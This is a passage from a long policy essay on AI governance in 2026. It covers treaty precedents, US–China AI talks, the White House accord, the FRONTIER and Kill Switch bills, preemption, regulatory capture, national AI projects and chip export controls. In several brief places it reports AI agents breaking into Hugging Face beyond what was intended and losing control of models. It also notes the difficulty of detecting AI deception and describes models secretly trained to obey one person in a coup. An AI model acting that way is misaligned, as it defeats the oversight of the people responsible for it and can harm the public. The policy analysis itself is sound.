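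The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went much worse. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret programme to make weapons from anthrax, smallpox and other diseases. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

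| | START | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of stopping | Low, because the Cold War was ending and both sides kept thousands of warheads | Low for the United States, which had already renounced these weapons, but higher for Soviet leaders who valued them |
| Ease of detection | High, because satellites could see missile silos and inspectors could visit them | Low, because the work resembles medical research and the treaty provided no inspections |
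| Result | Both sides made the cuts | The Soviet Union cheated for about two decades |

Distrust also played a part. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly making them too. Inspections might have corrected that belief, although they would not have stopped officials who wanted the weapons anyway.

An AI pause would require a larger sacrifice than either treaty, because AI companies earn large sums and both governments expect the technology to strengthen their economies and armies. The difficulty of detecting violations would fall between the two cases. Large data centres, like missile silos, are big, expensive and hard to hide. Research into better training methods is closer to biological research, which is easier to hide. A treaty that covered only large training runs would therefore be easier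 to police than one that also covered research, as MIRI's would, but it would lose its effect as training methods improved.

Even if violations are easy to detect, a state can openly withdraw from an agreement. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, which had limited the size of battleships since the early 1920s. In 2002 the United States withdrew from a treaty with Russia that restricted missile defences. President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the country from protecting itself against terrorists and hostile states. Each government left openly because it thought the treaty no longer served its interests. An AI agreement would face the same pressure each time developers found a more profitable use for the systems it prohibited.

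### What the United States and China agreed in autumn 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI repeatedly between September and late November 2026, but their talks were about warning each other of accidents. Both governments had just rejected calls to slow down. On 14 September, after Amodei's essay, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. On the same day, Trump called fear of an AI takeover a "hoax".

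The Chinese statement is weaker evidence than it looks about what Beijing would do in a joint pause. Amodei had also asked for tighter controls on AI exports to China, as NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* pointed out, and China would probably have objected to those controls whatever it thought of slowing down. Chinese AI executives have generally not asked for a slowdown, though, and their government treats AI as a source of economic growth and national power. Mint also reported that China's internet regulator had updated its AI safety framework, which warns that the technology could develop beyond human control. Beijing officially acknowledges the risk, then, but it might still refuse to accept inspectors.

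On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to serious AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Trump and Xi Jinping approved the alert system at their Washington summit later that week. They also agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

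The announcement did not specify which incidents would trigger an alert or what each side would have to disclose, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted. On the day of the announcement, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead. If he is right, Chinese leaders might welcome a joint pause, which would keep the American lead from growing. That would count against the claim that China would never stop, but Trump's remarks also suggest that he sees a pause as a concession to China.

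On 10 November, Bessent described more ambitious plans, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November the alert system was still not working, and officials were mostly contacting each other directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The United States also restricted remote access to some advanced chips that day, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

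Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication about AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. They did not put this in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump spoke against AI regulation at the wider summit the same day.

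The next day he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" because AI might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details about what these would cover or when negotiations would begin. He had called the danger a hoax two months earlier, so the remark is a real change of tone, and it shows that he can support some limits if he negotiates them himself. But guardrails could mean anything from a telephone line to a cap on training, and neither leader has said he would pause if the other did.

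The public record therefore doesn't show which game China is playing. Trump's position is clearer. He says he wants to stay ahead and has said that slowing down would benefit China. While he holds that view, the United States is not a willing partner in a joint pause, whatever Xi would accept.

The alert channel could still give each government some evidence of whether the other can be trusted. A government that used it to report an accident at one of its own AI companies would be keeping its word despite the embarrassment. If each side reports only what the other already knows, neither will have much reason to believe the other's promises about secret data centres.

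## What government involvement can mean and how it can fail

A government could promise a rival that its companies had stopped training AI only if it could inspect and restrain those companies. The US government has no general power to do either. Many people who worry about AI want to change that, but "getting the government involved" could mean anything from asking executives to sign a statement to taking over their laboratories.

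The table lists the main options, from the least government control to the most.

| Form | What the government must know and do | Who gains power | Who resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Persuade companies to sign | The companies, which check themselves | Campaigners who want binding rules |
| Disclosure | Collect reports and notice when one is missing or false | Regulators, journalists and whistleblowers | Companies with secrets to protect |
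| Independent audit | Decide what counts as safe and which auditors to trust | Auditors | Companies, and legislators who dislike new agencies |
| Power to suspend | Recognise a danger quickly and check that work has stopped | A cabinet secretary or agency head | Companies, investors and people who distrust whoever holds office |
| Licensing | Judge a developer or a model in advance | The licensing agency, and companies that already have a licence | Start-ups and developers who give their models away |
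| Public ownership | Hire the researchers, run the computers and keep both secure | The president and probably the armed forces | Shareholders, civil liberties groups and rival states |

Mistakes are more serious towards the bottom of the table. An official who overlooks a late report may do little harm. Wrongly refusing a licence could ruin a company, and wrongly granting one gives a dangerous model the government's approval.

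### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. The companies also promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as OpenAI's agents had done that summer.

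Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it adds no regulatory requirements. It also doesn't set up a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore choose a friendly auditor and an easy test. If it broke its promise, it would risk bad publicity but no fine. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train their own models, did not sign.

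The accord may matter most as a precedent. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Supporters of an audit law can quote this to any company that later calls outside audits unworkable. Opponents can reply that the companies are already doing what the law would require.

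Trump had taken a similar approach in June, with an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for government review before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) contrasted this with Biden's order, which had required developers to share safety information. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed Trump's version. A developer can decline the review and still release the model, so the review does not amount to a licence. However, a company that wants federal contracts might find it hard to refuse.

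### Disclosure laws in the states and the European Union

Several states legally require measures that are voluntary under the accord. California's SB 53, which requires safety plans and incident reports, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has a closely related measure, SB 315.

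A state needs few experts to enforce disclosure laws, which helps explain why states passed them first. But a company can usually comply by publishing a poor plan and following it. Disclosure makes AI safer only if somebody reads the plan and can respond, as a customer can by switching to another company or a legislator can by writing a stricter law.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. A developer whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $900 million, compared with $1 million per violation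 in California.

The duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models stayed in place in 2026, when delays to the Act mostly affected other rules. Duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. An amending law postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

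### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would add audits and a power to suspend. Its duties depend on a developer's size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The financial tests cover the previous three years.

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
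| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly outside audit |
| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Submit to continuous assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The yearly audit would check only whether a company had followed its own framework. The licensed verifiers would have the harder job of deciding whether its precautions were good enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts precautions as good enough if they make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a verifier expected a model to bring $300 billion in benefits and gave it a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be $100 billion and the model would pass. At a 5% chance,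 the expected damage would be $500 billion and the model would fail. The result depends on the verifier's estimate, and nobody has a reliable way to tell a 1% chance of such a disaster from a 5% one.

The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if he decided that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and he could renew it only after making a new finding. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation. A company earning $50 million a day from the model (an invented figure) would still make money after paying one such fine, so the threat of criminal prosecution for wilful violations might matter more.

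Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face, because the bill counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. But the secretary could have suspended the model only after finding a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also noted that the government would learn about many incidents but could act only on the largest.

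The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. This power would come into use later than the commerce secretary's, after harm had begun, and would do little about copies of a model that people had already downloaded or stolen. The FRONTIER Act would make the commerce secretary's orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, so Congress would have to reconcile the two bills.

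Neither bill has become law. Even if the next Congress passed the FRONTIER Act quickly, developers would have a year before their first frameworks and compliance audits were due.

### Who governs: the fight over preemption

Companies that dislike state AI laws want Congress to replace them. Under the constitutional doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also stop states from regulating a subject without passing any rules of its own.

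In 2025 Republican leaders put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The idea was less unpopular than the margin suggests, because a compromise among Republicans had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it.

Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 called for the Justice Department's task force on state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to cancel state laws. That seems right, but he can still make such laws expensive to defend. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced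 it with a weaker law before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Colorado's politicians had been trying to rewrite the law since 2024.

Political pressure can stop a state AI bill without a lawsuit, as it did in Utah. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia to drop HB 286, his transparency bill. It closely resembled California's SB 53, with almost the same thresholds, but added child protection plans for popular chatbots. A Utah House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote,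 and he plans to bring the bill back.

In Washington, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act offered the industry a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development in return for federal safety rules. A group of House Democrats working on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said it would turn a floor for state legislation into a "federal ceiling".

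When the two introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, they had narrowed preemption to catastrophic risk. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, but states could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. The change won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But the narrower clause was still aimed at the state laws that matter most for frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois.

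On 19 November, after the Democrats' victory, Trahan announced a switch to floor preemption, under which stricter state laws survive. If federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, a state's 72-hour deadline would remain in force, but a 30-day deadline would not. It would be harder to tell which law was stricter if a state required detailed public reports and federal law required confidential ones with more technical detail. A court might then have to decide which protected people better. Trahan had not released the bill's full text by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

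The switch makes the bill easier for Democrats to support but takes away the industry's main reason to accept it. Suppose, using invented figures, that state laws cost a developer $150 million a year and the federal law would cost $200 million. The developer's annual costs would rise by $50 million if the federal law replaced the state laws, but by up to $200 million if it had to follow both, depending on how much the requirements overlapped. Republicans could block the new version in the Senate, and Trump, whose White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", could veto it.

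Companies have a reasonable case for uniform rules, at least in other areas. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, told a panel on 1 December that conflicting state laws could drive small businesses out of some states. But a company that trains a model with 10^26 operations is not small, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that one compliance team could probably handle all three. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, an estimate that rests on the group's own assumptions.

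Republicans and Democrats each prefer the level of government they expect to control. Republicans who usually defend states' rights want the federal government to overrule California, while Democrats who usually favour national standards are defending state power as long as Trump is president. A federal minimum standard would fit the safety argument better than either position, since it would cover developers in every state and still let states set stricter rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that none of the panellists was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

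### Whether officials know enough

Many critics doubt that officials understand AI well enough to regulate it. Schruers said that lawmakers must first decide what an audit would measure. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants stronger federal rules but questioned whether existing agencies have the expertise to enforce them. In the European Union, the Commission justified its delay partly by saying that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were not finished.

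Governments can hire experts, however. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, recruited researchers from leading AI companies, and has tested frontier models before their release. It did this without a law compelling companies to cooperate, so its access depends on their consent, which limits its power. A government with a legal right to inspect models would still need a team like this to make much use of that right.

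The FRONTIER Act would let licensed verifiers supply the expertise. Officials would still need enough knowledge to judge the verifiers, and they would have only 180 days to write the licensing rules. Delegation can go wrong, as it did when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators for the House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that the agency had delegated too much and had failed to supervise Boeing properly.

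The main argument for government involvement in AI is that a government can bind every company in its territory, even if it knows less than they do, while a company with excellent engineers can bind only itself. Boeing had plenty of experts, but they worked for a company that wanted to sell aircraft. After the second 737 MAX crash, governments around the world grounded the plane, although Boeing still insisted it was safe. The FAA was one of the last regulators to act, but once it did, no American airline could gain by continuing to fly the plane.

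### Regulatory capture

An expert agency may still serve the companies it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and shape it for their own benefit. He thought companies especially valued rules that kept out new competitors. In one test, he examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back competition from road haulage. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers relied on them more and where railways had less to fear from them.

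Andreessen made much the same charge against AI companies that support regulation. But the 17 AI policy experts Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) were mainly concerned that companies would use their influence to get weak regulation or none, or regulation with the wrong priorities. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems officials discuss), and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Interviews with so few people can identify ways of gaining influence but can't measure how well they work.

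OpenAI's conduct in Europe fits the experts' concern. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that while Sam Altman was publicly calling for regulation, OpenAI was privately asking EU officials to relax parts of the AI Act. The company argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves, and the final law did not treat them that way. But legislators may have had other reasons, since the same model can be used for a low-risk task, such as helping with homework, or a high-risk one, such as screening job applicants.

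Such doubts led Daniel Carpenter and David Moss to argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that critics diagnose capture too readily. Anyone who claims capture should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it, and that the industry caused the move. The EU's delay of its high-risk rules meets only part of this test. More than 40 European companies had asked for a delay, but the missing standards were also a real problem.

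Several features of the FRONTIER Act would make capture easier:

- Developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Only a handful of companies would need one, so a verifier that offended a client could lose much of its income.
- Licensed verifiers would be immune from most lawsuits over disasters caused by the models they assessed.
- The new under secretary could raise the compute and revenue thresholds but not lower them. If better methods produced a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring it under the law.
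- Verifiers' reports to the government would be exempt from freedom of information requests, which would make a lenient verifier harder to spot.

The bill also has safeguards. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the industry, and the under secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved unsafe. Congress's audit office would report on verifiers' independence every year. But the July version gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

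The best evidence for a stronger safeguard comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors, who often falsely reported emissions just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes how researchers randomly selected some factories for a new system, which assigned each factory an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories reduced their pollution. The reform might work less well for AI, because measuring smoke is much easier than measuring whether an AI might deceive its developer. But Congress could adopt it by having the government assign the verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers.

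Leaving AI unregulated would not prevent companies from steering policy, because most of them may want no regulation. The danger of regulatory capture is a better argument against licensing than against incident reporting, because officials can use licenses to exclude a company's competitors but can do few favors for companies through incident reporting.

The choice of regulator also matters. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. The FRONTIER Act would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to promote American business.

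### Concentrated and military power

Other critics fear that a government would abuse its power over AI. In February 2026 the Defense Department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The company sued, and the next month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. Officials had used the government's purchasing powers to punish a company for keeping its own safety limits, and a president with direct power to suspend AI models could do so more easily.

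The FRONTIER Act would give that power to the commerce secretary, whom the president appoints and can dismiss. The secretary could ignore the advice of the under secretary, who would be the official with AI expertise. In general, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a company could lose 45 days, or half of a three-month lead, before a judge heard its case. However, the secretary would have to tell Congress about each order within three days and could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. A company could also demand a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. Earlier access to a court would add protection but make a real emergency harder to deal with.

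The bill does much less to limit the government's own use of AI. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. A military system could therefore pose the same danger as a commercial one without triggering the bill's emergency powers. Landau-Taylor, who warned that the safety movement would end up encouraging military AI, could cite this exemption as evidence.

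Keeping the government out would leave power over AI with a few chief executives, whom voters cannot remove. Those executives could still sell their systems to the military without anyone's permission. A law that gives the government narrow powers, makes it publish its reasons and lets courts review its decisions restrains both sides better than a private bargain between a president and six companies. But that restraint depends on officials obeying the courts, and a powerful enough AI could help a leader defy them.

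### A national AI project

Public ownership of frontier AI would give the government the most control. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would start a government project to build superintelligence. He thought private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies and should not command a technology with such military importance. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The government has not taken over any frontier developer.

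People who fear accidents have their own reason to like the idea, which is that if five American companies became one project, they would no longer need to cut corners to beat each other. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, when nobody knows how capable any team is, the danger rises with the number of teams multiplied by the enmity between them. If there were five American teams and one Chinese team, merging the American teams would cut the number from six to two, so the danger would fall unless enmity at least tripled. With a maximum capability of 1 and a starting enmity of 0.25, the chance of disaster before the merger is 33%. If enmity then doubles to 0.5, both remaining teams take full precautions and the danger disappears, but if it rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 50%.

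Enmity could well rise that much. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would notice an American Manhattan Project for AI and treat it as a bid for military dominance. China might respond with a similar project or try to sabotage the American one. Opening the American project to foreign inspectors would make it less alarming, but would give up much of the secrecy that Aschenbrenner wanted.

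In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued against a single project, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. They were unsure whether it would improve security or slow the race with China. Customers, investors and governments can now turn to another developer if one behaves badly, and employees can leave for a rival. They would lose those options if there were only one, secret project.

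Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar described a worse danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A leader who wants to seize power illegally has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI systems that could do these people's jobs would remove that obstacle, especially if someone had secretly trained the systems to obey one person. Their suggested safeguards include training AI to refuse illegal orders, having several independent groups inspect models for hidden loyalties, and giving more than one branch of government access to the most capable systems.

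A national project would also be hard to undo. After the Second World War, Congress gave the federal government a monopoly on nuclear materials, and it did not let private companies own reactors under licence until 1954. By then the government had built a large stock of nuclear weapons, which it kept. A government that took over AI to make it safe could likewise hand back the commercial work and keep the military systems.

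## Restricting bad actors and deciding who they are

A government that took over frontier AI could keep the military systems for itself. Yet most proposals to keep AI away from bad actors rely on that same government to decide who the bad actors are. These proposals have gone further in Congress than any proposed pause. Part of their appeal is that people who disagree about who the bad actors are can still agree that they shouldn't have powerful AI.

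### Who counts as a bad actor

Terrorist groups are the clearest example of the "bad actors" whom people expect to use AI to do serious harm. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Two years earlier it had sprayed anthrax from a building in the city but harmed nobody, apparently because it had grown a strain used in vaccines. The cult had money, trained scientists and the wish to kill, but it lacked the skill with biological weapons that many people fear AI could supply. Even the terrorist label can look wrong later, however. Nelson Mandela stayed on a US terrorism watch list until 2008, nine years after he stepped down as president of South Africa.

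A rival state is harder to classify. Officials in Washington and Beijing could each sincerely call the other a bad actor, since each expects the other to turn AI into military power. American agencies also disagree with one another. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 150,000 advanced chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies.

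A person's own government could do more harm with AI than a terrorist group could, because it has police, an army and everyone's tax records. But no American official is responsible for putting the United States on a list of bad actors. Judges can rule against particular acts, voters can replace a president, and a supplier can refuse to sell to the government.

The phrase "bad actors" doesn't cover well-meaning companies whose AI systems cause harm. Almost any official list of trusted developers would have included OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

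### Why these restrictions win votes

In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to advance the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would limit chip sales to China (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Support for a pause, by contrast, comes mostly from the left of one party. The difference makes sense under Wilson's theory, which sorts policies by who is burdened and who benefits. A pause would deny American voters products they might want, while limiting chip sales seems to protect all Americans and burden foreigners, who can't vote.

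Some American companies also gain. In 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American customers buy advanced chips before Chinese customers could. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon and Microsoft, both huge buyers of chips, supported it. In Yandle's story, the two companies would be the bootleggers and national security officials would be the Baptists.

Restrictions don't hurt only outsiders. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026, and that the Dutch company ASML, which makes chip-making machines, expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. Restrictions on models would fall on foreign customers, on developers who publish their models, and on researchers who study them. Many of these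 companies are rich and well organised, and Olson's theory predicts that they would fight. Nvidia fought the GAIN AI Act. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against it, and Congress dropped the measure from the 2025 defence bill.

### Chip export controls

An American company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and officials can refuse it or attach conditions. When the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to license Nvidia's H200, it demanded 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. This gave the government a financial reason to approve the sales it was supposed to police.

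Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but that none had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China. Licensed H200s have probably added less to China's computing power than chips obtained by getting around the export controls.

Chinese companies can get around the export controls in two main ways. A buyer in a third country can order servers and pass them on, or a Chinese company can rent chips that stay in a data centre abroad. Renting was a loophole until 19 November 2026, when a new rule began to require licences for some overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Grunewald (2026) estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up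 almost half of China's AI computing power.

#### Megaspeed and Nvidia's chief executive

Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, Grunewald writes. Investigators also suspect it of helping to move chips into China. The US Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). Yet Commerce did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List until 23 November 2026. The list restricts what American companies may sell to a buyer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, while a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Nobody had proved the smuggling allegations by early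 December.

The case became a political scandal because of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with her, but has denied giving her confidential information and says he didn't believe she was a spy. He resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's board to take him back.

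Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smugglers had got computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said Nvidia had not found proof that Megaspeed was responsible, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang conceded in his written statement to the committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

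The affair doesn't show where any chips went, but it weakened Huang, the most effective opponent of export controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called him "very naive" about the country.

Huang also said he had donated $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, says the gift came months before the approval of H200 sales. The timing doesn't prove a bargain, but companies will have a reason to please the president as long as his administration can decide licences case by case.

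#### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, agreed on the day of the hearing to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already approved them, according to Eastland, but Congress had not passed the package by 4 December.

| Bill | Main restriction | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips or their equivalents, and limits on renting them abroad | The ban may be temporary |
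| Chip Security Act | A way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad | Smugglers may disable or deceive the trackers |
| MATCH Act | Tighter limits on selling chip-making machines to China | It depends on allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, or on forcing their companies to comply |

Accounts of the AI OVERWATCH Act differ on how long its ban would last. Lau and colleagues described a permanent ban, while Eastland, writing three days later, gave a minimum of 18 months. A temporary ban would give Nvidia another chance to lobby when it ended. As introduced, the bill would also have let Congress block a licence by enacting a joint resolution within 30 days. The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would probably have needed two-thirds of each chamber to stop a sale he wanted.

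Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, when Congress was about to require tracking, Nvidia announced that it would make some cloud companies outside the United States install software that can report where their chips are. The technical objection was apparently weaker than it had sounded, although the software has not yet been tested against a determined smuggler.

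A better argument from opponents is that if American law keeps Nvidia out of China, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will have a large protected market in which to improve. This could matter a great deal over a decade. But Chinese leaders wanted to replace American chips anyway, and the MATCH Act would make it harder for Huawei's suppliers to buy the machines they need.

### Checks on who may use the strongest models

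A developer that runs a model on its own computers can decide who uses it. It can ask for identification, refuse dangerous requests, look for suspicious activity and close accounts. People get around these checks with false identities, borrowed accounts and jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards.

Dangerous users are also rare, which makes them hard to pick out. Suppose 200 of a model's 200 million users are dangerous, and a check catches 99% of them but flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (all the numbers are invented). It would flag 198 dangerous users and about 200,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged user in a thousand would be dangerous. It's easier to limit the riskiest abilities to a hundred approved organisations, but that excludes most university researchers and small companies.

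In June 2026 the US government used nationality to decide whose access to restrict. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic turned both models off for every customer to ensure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

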